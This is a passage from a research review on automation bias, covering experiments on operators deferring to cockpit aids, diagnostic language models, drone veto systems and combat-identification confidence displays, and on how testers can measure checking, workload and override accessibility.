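An operator who obeys a false alert may never have checked the gauges, or may have read them correctly and believed the computer anyway.

Skitka tried to separate these causes with written scenarios in which nobody could overlook the contradiction. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which varied the reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. Scenarios about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people do not generally discount gauges in favour of a computer,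 and that commission errors come mainly from failing to look at the gauges.

That conclusion goes further than the scenarios can support. Reading on paper that the gauges are 90% reliable and the computer 50% is different from being a pilot who hears an alarm and has to decide whether to look. The average for the aircraft scenario also hid a split, with one cluster of students leaning towards the gauges and another towards the computer.

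In the car and reactor scenarios, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, and the students leaned towards whichever recommended action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the cockpit experiments, the aid's wrong instructions were always to act, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something different. Some of the apparent deference to the machine may therefore be a preference for acting. A military tester could separate the two by planting wrong advice to hold fire as well as wrong advice to shoot.

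Researchers in Berlin measured checking more directly, by recording which readings people opened. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the task, a simulation called AutoCAMS in which participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, an alarm comes on and an aid offers a diagnosis. The participant can accept it and order the repair, or check it first. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis, so the researchers can tell from the log whether the participant opened everything needed before accepting it. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, which gives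 them a reason to skip the checks.

In two experiments of this kind that Bahner, Manzey and others published in 2008, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. 21% of participants accepted it in one experiment and 75% in the other. The tasks were much the same, so this difference is a good reason not to quote any single percentage as the rate of automation bias. The logs differed less between the experiments. Participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had generally been accepting the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly. Only a minority of those who opened all the necessary readings still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Most of these commission errors therefore began as complacency, as Skitka had suspected.

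But a minority of participants checked and still got it wrong. Manzey and colleagues concluded from the second experiment in their 2012 paper that commission errors can arise in three ways. A person may check too little, see the contradiction but discount it, or open the right reading without taking in what it shows, which they compare to "looking but not seeing". A tester can easily identify incomplete checking from a log of clicks, but can't use the log to distinguish discounting from inattention, because in both cases the participant opens all the readings and then makes the wrong decision. To distinguish them, the tester could ask participants to state the reading before deciding, though this risks putting them on guard.

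It is less clear whether the form of the advice matters. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three aids: one that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed what to do about it, and one that carried out the repair once the student confirmed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, and signs of automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. Earlier studies they review had found differences. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots in simulated icing, where wrong information did more harm if the aid recommended a response than if it only described where the ice was. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern for command-and-control decisions, with the most harm when the aid named a single best option. Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked more when the aid would act unless they vetoed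 it, although that aid also gave them a fixed period to do so. Withholding a recommendation may reduce the bias, but the evidence is too mixed for a designer to rely on it.

### Which remedies worked

If most commission errors come from not looking, the obvious remedy is to make people look. Several ways of doing so had disappointing results.

Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots, with no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This second result came from a post hoc analysis, and these pilots may have been more careful to begin with. Accountability did help in two of the studies that Goddard reviewed. An experimenter's demand for accountability may add little for airline pilots because they already expect to answer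 for their mistakes.

Adding a second person did not reduce errors either in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which compared people working alone with two-person crews. Skitka's NASA report on the experiment describes 144 students, who made up 48 solo crews and 48 pairs and performed the same cockpit task as before, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. Across all crews, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and pairs did no better than individuals on either. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of half an error in six. The second student also had a distracting task and no controls. A partner whose only duty was to check the aid might do better,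 but this experiment gives no reason to assume that a second person will catch errors the first one misses.

The same experiment tested three kinds of training. Students who were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map made an average of 3.84 commission errors. Those told that they must check made 3.31. A third group, who were also told to check but were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them, made 2.59. Only this added explanation reduced errors significantly, and the third group still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference, perhaps because people soon stop noticing a warning that always appears.

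None of these measures reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives operators an occasion to check the instruments, but they get no such prompt when the aid misses something. To catch what it has missed, they have to keep scanning the instruments, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. The next group of experiments adds other tasks, which makes this scanning harder.

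Practice with a failing aid looks more promising. In the Berlin studies, participants checked the aid's diagnoses less if they had never experienced it failing, for example during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey built such failures into training as a possible remedy. Manzey and colleagues later found that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice. Skitka's students had all been told that their aid was fallible, but most of them obeyed it anyway, so experiencing a failure seems to be more effective than a warning.

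The clearest benefit of this practice is that people check more. More checking should reduce commission errors, but it does not always prevent them, since some participants opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The effect may also fade, because an operator who sees one failure in training may stop checking during a year of work with a system that never visibly fails.

### When the error is fluent text

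In Skitka's cockpit experiment, the students knew that the gauges were right and only had to see whether one was in the red zone. Wrong advice from a language model is harder to check. The contrary evidence may be a symptom in the third paragraph of a patient's history, and seeing that it conflicts with the diagnosis takes expertise as well as attention. The model's advice may be mostly right, with one bad step in the middle. The advice also comes with reasons, which can make it seem that the diagnosis already accounts for the conflicting symptom.

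Most of the direct evidence on planted errors in such advice comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the model's advice was unaltered, while for the others it contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model's advice.

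A wrong diagnosis is also more complicated to score than a wrong button press. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which advice each physician had seen. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. Physicians chose the best diagnosis in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half the cases contained planted errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the gap in the cases with errors must have been about 29 percentage points.

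Automation bias, the trial's explanation for this gap, probably accounts for only part of it. Both groups had advice from the model, so the physicians given flawed advice also missed the help that good advice gave their colleagues. If physicians working alone would have chosen the best diagnosis 80% of the time, most of the gap would be lost help, and only the drop below 80% would be harm from the errors. A third group working without the model would have separated the two effects, as one did in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment.

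Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases for all participants. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a green, amber or red light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

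This is useful, but the physicians may not have become more vigilant. The lights gave them new information about which answers were likely to be wrong, so a physician who just deferred to the lights would also have improved. That physician would miss any mistake the rating models shared with the first model. The trial also tested both cues together, so it cannot show whether the benchmark figure had any effect. Experiments on target identification have examined stated reliability more closely.

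Citations, a more familiar aid to checking, can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. The model's errors were real rather than planted. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 23 of the 736 decisions (3%), a physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one, a lower rate than Goddard found for older text-based aids.

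The figures look worse when the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Physician thought a source supported the model's answer | Physician thought no source supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

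When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the model, physicians gave up their own right answer about two times in three. When no source did, they almost always kept their answer, but they also rejected most of the model's good advice. Apparent support made physicians much less ready to object. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, the signal detection criterion, c, was about −0.91 without support and 0.56 with it. Sensitivity, d′, was also lower with support, at about 0.35 compared with 0.99, but there were so few wrong answers that this difference could be due to chance.

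Relying on the sources was reasonable on average, since the model was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But we can't be sure that the sources caused the deference. Physicians judged them after seeing the answer, and those who already found it persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Randomly assigning supportive-looking sources to planted errors would test whether the sources cause deference.

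Still, the result shows a problem that the cockpit experiments did not have. A gauge was independent of the aid, so checking it could reveal the aid's mistake. A language model's sources come from the same search that produced its answer, and a physician who checks only those may become more confident in the mistake. That physician would look careful in a log of opened sources. A tester who plants an error in fluent text therefore needs to record whether the person consulted anything the model did not supply, such as the original case notes or, for an intelligence analyst, the raw sensor data.

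## Monitoring and overriding automation under heavy workload

All of Skitka's students had to operate a joystick, so her experiment can't show how much of their failure to check came from being busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had already compared busy people with people who had nothing else to do. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that was meant to detect malfunctions, catching any it missed themselves.

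In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. In others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people supervising the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people supervising the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability changed.

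The likely explanation is that checking competes with other work. Neglecting the tracking task has visible results within seconds, but a malfunction that the routine has missed may go unnoticed for much longer. People with nothing else to do can check without neglecting another task. Constant reliability makes the problem worse because it gives people no reason to reconsider how often they check, whereas periodic drops in reliability prompt them to. People relaxing because a machine is good can't fully explain this effect, since the constant conditions included a routine that was poor throughout.

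A short test in which operators only watch the system could therefore miss complacency that would appear on a busy shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not remove complacency, so using experienced operators doesn't solve this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that although more automation often lowers workload, people who have only been monitoring a system need time after noticing a failure to work out what the system is doing before they can intervene.

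### Accepting advice that people distrust

People who are warned that a system may be unreliable may not have time to be more careful. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, tested this on 40 US Air Force graduate students and officer cadets. They played weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft, while software recommended where to send each fighter. Half read that an enemy attack had temporarily disabled the system and that its recommendations were now in question. Half of the warned participants and half of the others had a heavy task load, with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy forces. The table shows the average share of recommendations that each group of ten accepted.

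| | Light task load | Heavy task load |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 84% |
| Warned about reliability | 42% | 62% |

The warned groups reported similar trust in the software afterwards, averaging 3.5 on a six-point scale under light load and 3.4 under heavy load, but the heavy-load group accepted 20 percentage points more of its advice. Because the groups were small, the size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37 points after correction for multiple comparisons.

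The controls probably contributed to participants' reliance on the recommendations. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks, plus positioning it on the map. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and a single menu item accepted all current recommendations at once. Participants who doubted the advice may still have followed it because they were too busy to direct the aircraft by hand.

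Daly measured how much advice people accepted, not how often they accepted bad advice, so the busy group's behaviour was not necessarily automation bias. Accepting a doubtful recommendation may be better than leaving a fighter idle. But Daly warned that an attacker who corrupted a system's recommendations could do more damage if its operators were also overloaded. He suggested adding staff when a system's reliability is in doubt.

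### Recommendations for redirecting missiles

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied a similar problem for the US Navy. The Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. It expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike and wanted some to circle until a new target appeared. Someone would then have to choose which missile to divert.

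Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to redirect. Sixty-four engineering students each made two decisions using a printed grid of missiles and targets, which showed how long remained to redirect each missile. For one decision, the grid also ranked three candidate missiles. For half of the students, this scenario included intelligence that the software could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

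The recommendations made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students who saw a wrong recommendation made more errors than those who saw a right one (p = 0.024), and they did not take significantly longer to decide. If they had noticed the conflict and tried to resolve it, they would probably have slowed down.

But the scenario with the wrong recommendation also gave students an extra piece of information to weigh, which may have made it harder regardless of the recommendation. A better comparison would give the same information to students who received no recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their result doesn't establish cause and effect. They designed the next prototype cautiously, with software that would work out which missiles could reach the target but would not recommend one. The operator would avoid a tedious search through 128 missiles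 but would still use their own judgement to choose one.

### Consent and veto

Designers also have to decide what happens when an operator doesn't respond to a proposal. A system that requires consent doesn't act until the operator agrees, while one that allows a veto acts unless the operator stops it in time. Patriot's semi-automatic mode required consent, and its automatic mode allowed a veto.

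The choice between requiring consent and allowing a veto depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, five of them wrong, and the operator is too busy to answer 30. On average, 28.5 of those 30 will be right and 1.5 wrong. Requiring consent blocks all 30, while allowing a veto lets them all proceed. For the unanswered proposals, consent is therefore better only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as failing to take a right one. That may well be true of a strike on a building, but probably not of a defence against incoming missiles.

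For *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people for their drone, military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of them armed and fired the weapons themselves, using one of three displays. For the other three, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action in a box shown beforehand for up to 30 seconds. Everyone completed one session with seven unexpected events and one with 13, some of which came in quick succession.

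In each session, chat messages cancelled some of the targets. These cancellations worked much like planted errors because the operator had to notice that the plan was out of date. Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones. Each participant nominally had three chances to make this error in the busier session and two in the quieter one, so the error rates were roughly 19% and 4%. The true number of chances varied because a drone had to reach the target first.

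Cummings and Mitchell suggest that people who could veto automatic firing showed automation bias, but the evidence is thin. Only three people used each display, and the differences between displays were not significant. People who fired by hand using a text table also destroyed more cancelled targets than those using either of the other manual displays. They had no automatic firing to defer to, so they may have missed the chat messages, and the people with a veto may have done the same.

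The people with a veto scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, though the difference was only marginally significant. They had fewer actions to perform and more time to look at the screens, but they did not stop more of the wrong strikes. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance. This is sensible given the harm a wrong strike can do, although their experiment does not establish that a veto causes more wrong strikes.

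Other comparisons are also inconclusive. Cummings and Mitchell describe two experiments by Ruff and colleagues on supervising several drones. In the first, consent produced better performance and situational awareness than either manual control or veto, but in the second it made no difference. In Cummings and Mitchell's own study, the display closest to consent gave the worst overall performance under heavy load. It highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested moving attacks to relieve them. Operators requested many delays in response, which created more work, and they treated uncertain predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead as if they were as likely as those for the next five. The highlighting and suggestions may have affected performance more than the need for consent did.

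Another weakness of consent is that people may agree to something they don't understand. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. In each descent, either the air traffic controller's clearance contained conflicting goals or the aircraft's automation was going to carry out the clearance inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts and let the action proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst with conflicts in how the automation would carry out the clearance, particularly when it did more than they expected.

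Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot changes the landing runway. Pilots often don't notice because they check only the change they requested. Even if the system required the pilot's consent, a pilot could approve the new runway and unknowingly approve the deletion too. A confirmation button wouldn't help much unless the display also listed everything the action would change.

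### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Armed forces want one person to supervise many drones, which makes these problems harder. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* summarises earlier simulations in which one operator could control 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, at various levels of autonomy.

There is no single limit on how many drones one person can supervise, because it depends on how much attention each drone needs. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. One person can supervise six such drones, giving each 20 seconds in every two minutes. If the operator also spends ten seconds checking each request against independent evidence, each drone needs 30 seconds in every 130, and the limit falls to four. An operator assigned as many drones as they can keep busy may therefore have no time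 to catch the drones' mistakes. Even four is optimistic, because it assumes that requests arrive at convenient intervals.

When several tasks arrive together, operators have to neglect something. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to control all four, missed six targets, sent one drone through a threat area and left another circling for nearly five minutes. Two participants are too few to show which strategy is better, but concentrating on fewer drones seems sensible if the others can wait safely. If the drones act unless the operator vetoes them, one that the operator is ignoring can still fire.

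*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. One person can supervise 100 robots in some sense, but might not notice when one of them is wrong.

AI advisers might raise the number of drones an operator can manage. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people running simulated search-and-rescue missions thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with an adviser and 6.83 without it, although the adviser also gave them additional tasks. These are the operators' own estimates, so a commander should not assign them more drones on that basis alone.

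### Whether an override works in the time available

An operator may notice an error and decide to stop it but still fail. Olson describes how, in April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that made the autopilot climb. The pilots tried to continue the landing, but on that aircraft pushing against the control stick did not override the autopilot, and they did not work out that they had to disengage it. The aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

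The pilots were fighting the automation, not deferring to it. Counting them as people who failed to override a machine would be accurate but would suggest the wrong remedy. Testers can avoid this mistake by measuring how accessible an override is separately from whether operators choose to use it:

| Part of accessibility | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Visibility | How many operators can find the control without help, and how quickly |
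| Steps | The clicks, entries and permissions needed to make it work |
| Time | How long operators take, compared with how long they have |
| Confirmation | Whether the display shows that the override has taken effect, and how soon |
| Reversibility | Whether operators can undo a mistaken override, and how long that takes |
| Cost | The extra work, delay, lost score or criticism that follows |

Testers should also count the steps needed to accept advice. In Daly's simulation, the three clicks needed to direct an aircraft may have seemed burdensome only because accepting every recommendation was so easy. Operators can also miss information that is on the screen. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error because the layout was poor. An override control on a cluttered page could be just as easy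 to overlook.

Operators need confirmation of what a command has done, such as which functions a "stop" command has stopped, because the same input can have different effects in different modes. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crew approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in another mode, so the entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed.

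Suppose a drone will fire in 20 seconds unless its operator vetoes the shot. The operator takes 6 seconds to notice the alert, 9 to check the target and 4 to enter the veto, which leaves 1 second to spare. If the operator must first spend 2 seconds clearing another alert, the veto comes 1 second too late.

An operator who takes 19 seconds on average may still often miss a 20-second window, because completion times vary. If the total time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the operator will be late about 37% of the time, or about 63% with the extra alert. To finish in time on 95% of occasions, the operator would need a window of about 24 seconds without the extra alert and 26 with it. Testers should therefore report how often operators finish in time, because the average alone could make a 20-second window look adequate.

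Skipping the check saves the operator nine seconds, so under time pressure operators may guess instead of checking. A log of what the operator opened would show the skipped checks, as it did in the Berlin experiments. A button that pauses the shot might help more than a faster way to veto it. The operator could notice the alert and press the button in 10 seconds, then check the target without a deadline. This works only if the operator can easily resume the attack and the delay does little harm.

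### Newer experiments on AI advice

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Rice and colleagues, who found more reliance in 2008, and Rieger and Manzey, who found less in 2022. Its own experiment helps explain why the answer can depend on what researchers measure. Twenty-eight pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI predictions. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

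Bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, so this count does not measure how far off the wrong answers were. When participants switched to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference is tentative because there were only 19 such cases in each condition.

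Participants also gave the AI more weight when they were short of time. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This was at least partly reasonable, because the countdown made their own judgement worse. Without AI, it raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, whereas with AI their average error under the countdown was 12.2. But relying more on the AI could also make its occasional mistakes more damaging.

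Other research suggests that workload can make people reject advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that people take less algorithmic advice when it takes more mental effort to process, and research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians who face large numbers of recommendations accept substantially fewer of them. The paper proposes that an AI that sometimes withholds advice could spare people who consider themselves experts the effort of repeatedly deciding whether to trust it, and so make them more willing to accept the advice it does give.

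The apparent conflict with Daly's result arises because the extra work came from different sources. In his simulation, operators had more aircraft to manage, and accepting advice was the quickest way to deal with them. With alert fatigue, the extra work is evaluating the advice, and the quickest response is to ignore it. Testers who raise workload should therefore specify whether they are adding vehicles to supervise or recommendations to evaluate.

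The tester also needs to consider how the system handles recommendations that an overloaded operator ignores. If the system needs the operator's consent to act, these recommendations lapse and the operator may appear to have algorithm aversion, but if it acts unless the operator vetoes, they go ahead and the operator may appear to have automation bias.

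## Target-identification aids that state their reliability or confidence

An operator who has thirty labels to judge but time to check only ten must choose which ten. Software can help by attaching a confidence figure to each label. An overall reliability figure, such as 70% correct, doesn't help with this choice because it is the same for every label.

Suppose a system labels 100 vehicles as hostile or friendly and gets 70 right. It is right 90% of the time on half of the vehicles and 50% of the time on the other half. The operator working alone is right 60% of the time on both halves. An operator who knows only the system's average accuracy should follow every label, and will get 70 right. An operator who sees accurate confidence figures can follow the labels that are 90% reliable and judge the other vehicles unaided, and will get 75 right. The gain disappears if the operator is also right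 only 50% of the time on the vehicles the system finds hard. That may be common, since smoke and distance make identification harder for both.

The figures help only if they are accurate. A machine is calibrated if, at every level of confidence it states, the share of right outputs matches that level:

Pr[output is right | stated confidence = p] = p

Confidence scores should be calibrated, so that outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. But calibration alone is not enough. If the system marked all 100 labels "70%" and 70 of them were right, it would be perfectly calibrated and the operator would still not know which ones to check.

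An operator is calibrated when their reliance rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. In *Trust in automation*, a standard review, Lee and See (2004) also ask how finely people distinguish better automation from worse when deciding how much to trust it, and whether they trust a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole. A briefing on average reliability can correct an operator's general level of trust, but it can't show when to trust the system less. According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, people who trust a system too much leave it alone for too long, while those who trust it too little neglect their other tasks to watch it.

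### Students searching for camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues studied how people use aids with different average reliability. The 91 students in the study looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, while the others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

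The researchers compared misuse, or relying on the aid when it was wrong, with disuse, or rejecting it when it was right. The misuse rate was higher at every level of reliability, averaging 27% against 13% for disuse. This does not by itself show that people defer too much, because the two rates have different bases. Over 226 slides, a 90% reliable aid would produce about 23 wrong outputs and 203 right ones. If misuse is measured as a share of the wrong outputs and disuse as a share of the right ones, a student at the average rates would make about 6 errors through misuse and 26 through disuse, or roughly 32 in all. A student who always followed the aid would make only 23, despite a misuse rate of 100%.

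In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between groups. People with the aid always did worse than an ideal user, who would combine its advice with their own evidence in the best way. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they didn't increase their dependence on the aid enough. A commander would most want operators to use the aid in these two conditions.

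In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three further studies with students and the Fort Sill slides. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

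The explanation therefore seems to have made students more forgiving of the aid's errors without helping them spot those errors. Knowing that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people could help a student catch its errors by looking harder at slides with shadows, but only if the student sees the shadow and judges it better than the aid did.

### Choosing which unit should fire

*Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) examined a later step in targeting, in which enemy targets are matched with friendly units that can attack them. Eighteen participants did this either unaided or with one of four kinds of software. One kind organised the relevant information. The other three recommended engagements, and the most directive of these named a single best option. The software was right 80% of the time in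 one condition and 60% in the other.

Correct advice made people faster. When the 80% reliable software was wrong, all three kinds of recommendation reduced accuracy more than organised information did. When the 60% reliable software was wrong, performance suffered with both organised information and recommendations. The researchers concluded that if designers can't guarantee reliable recommendations, they should give operators organised information or tools for inspecting the raw data.

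Even if people follow a larger share of the wrong recommendations from a more reliable system, as in the result at 80%, they may follow fewer wrong recommendations overall. Suppose they follow half of the wrong recommendations from a system that is 80% reliable and 35% of those from one that is 60% reliable. Out of 100 recommendations from each system, they will follow 10 wrong ones from the first and 14 from the second. A tester who plants the same number of errors in both systems will see that operators are more likely to follow each error from the more reliable system, but will not see the benefit of its making fewer errors.

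### When "unknown" is less reliable than "friend"

A single average can also hide differences between a system's outputs. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, describes an infantry device with a laser on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. When a soldier aims at someone, the laser sends a query and a working transponder replies. A reply is strong evidence that the person is a friend. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's had.

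The probability that an "unknown" person is an enemy depends on how often friends' transponders fail and on who is in the area. Suppose there are 100 enemies and 100 friends, and a quarter of the friends' transponders don't work. The device will return "unknown" for all the enemies and 25 friends, so an unknown person is an enemy 80% of the time. If half the transponders fail, that falls to 67%. If a quarter fail but 100 civilians without transponders are also present, it is 44%.

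Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested how people use such an aid in a simulation where they had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Earlier studies had not defined reliance clearly, so the team measured it with signal detection theory. A hit means shooting an enemy and a false alarm means shooting a friend, so a negative criterion (c) means the person shoots readily. The method compares the person's criterion with an ideal shooter's.

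*Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* gives the calculation for cases where both kinds of error are equally bad. If p is the probability of a signal, here an enemy, then:

β* = (1 − p) / p

c* = ln(β*) / d′

Suppose the shooter's own eyesight gives a d′ of 1.5. After an "unknown" that means an enemy 80% of the time, β* is 0.25 and the ideal criterion is about −0.92. At 67% the ideal criterion is −0.46, and at 44% it is 0.15, so the shooter should want slightly better evidence than usual before firing. A shooter whose criterion stays at −0.46 throughout relies on "unknown" too little at 80% and too much at 44%. The ideal criterion also depends on how bad each error is. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the ideal criterion in the 80% case rises from −0.92 to zero.

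Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability themselves. Telling them the true figure led to more appropriate trust and reliance. Skitka's warning to her students worked less well, perhaps because people can work out how far to adjust from a figure for a particular response, but not from a general statement that the aid can be wrong.

Bryant also reports that people who believed the device was more reliable tended to trust it more, and that people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. Belief and reliance had only a weak direct relationship, so he infers that trust connects the two. The correlations are consistent with this, because if trust were the only link and had a correlation of 0.5 with both belief and reliance, the correlation between belief and reliance would be just 0.25. But they don't prove it, since people might have come to trust the device because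 they relied on it.

In a second experiment, changing how the device was activated and the form of its feedback affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance.

The team then tested ways of displaying the reliability figure. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when the display used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were separate. This may be because a person aiming a rifle has little attention to spare for a second indicator.

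Studies of serving personnel tend to be small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested 12 soldiers in live-fire trials with an identification system that was either 60% or 100% reliable. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2026) tested 17 military aviators with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Samples this small can reveal large effects but are poorly suited to comparing displays.

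### Updated confidence for pilots in icing conditions

The clearest test of confidence information that changes over time comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew the system's overall reliability, and half also saw continually updated information about its confidence.

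Icing is a good test because acting on a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. Ice on the wings or the tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. For a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while for a tail stall the pilot pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps. A pilot who has followed the wrong advice must therefore notice that it isn't working and reverse those actions.

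Pilots who received updated confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The updates probably helped by giving pilots a reason to treat some advice as provisional. If an aircraft responds badly to a recovery attempt, the diagnosis may be wrong or the recovery may need more time. An overall reliability figure can't help the pilot tell which, because it is the same in both cases, whereas low or falling confidence suggests that the diagnosis is wrong.

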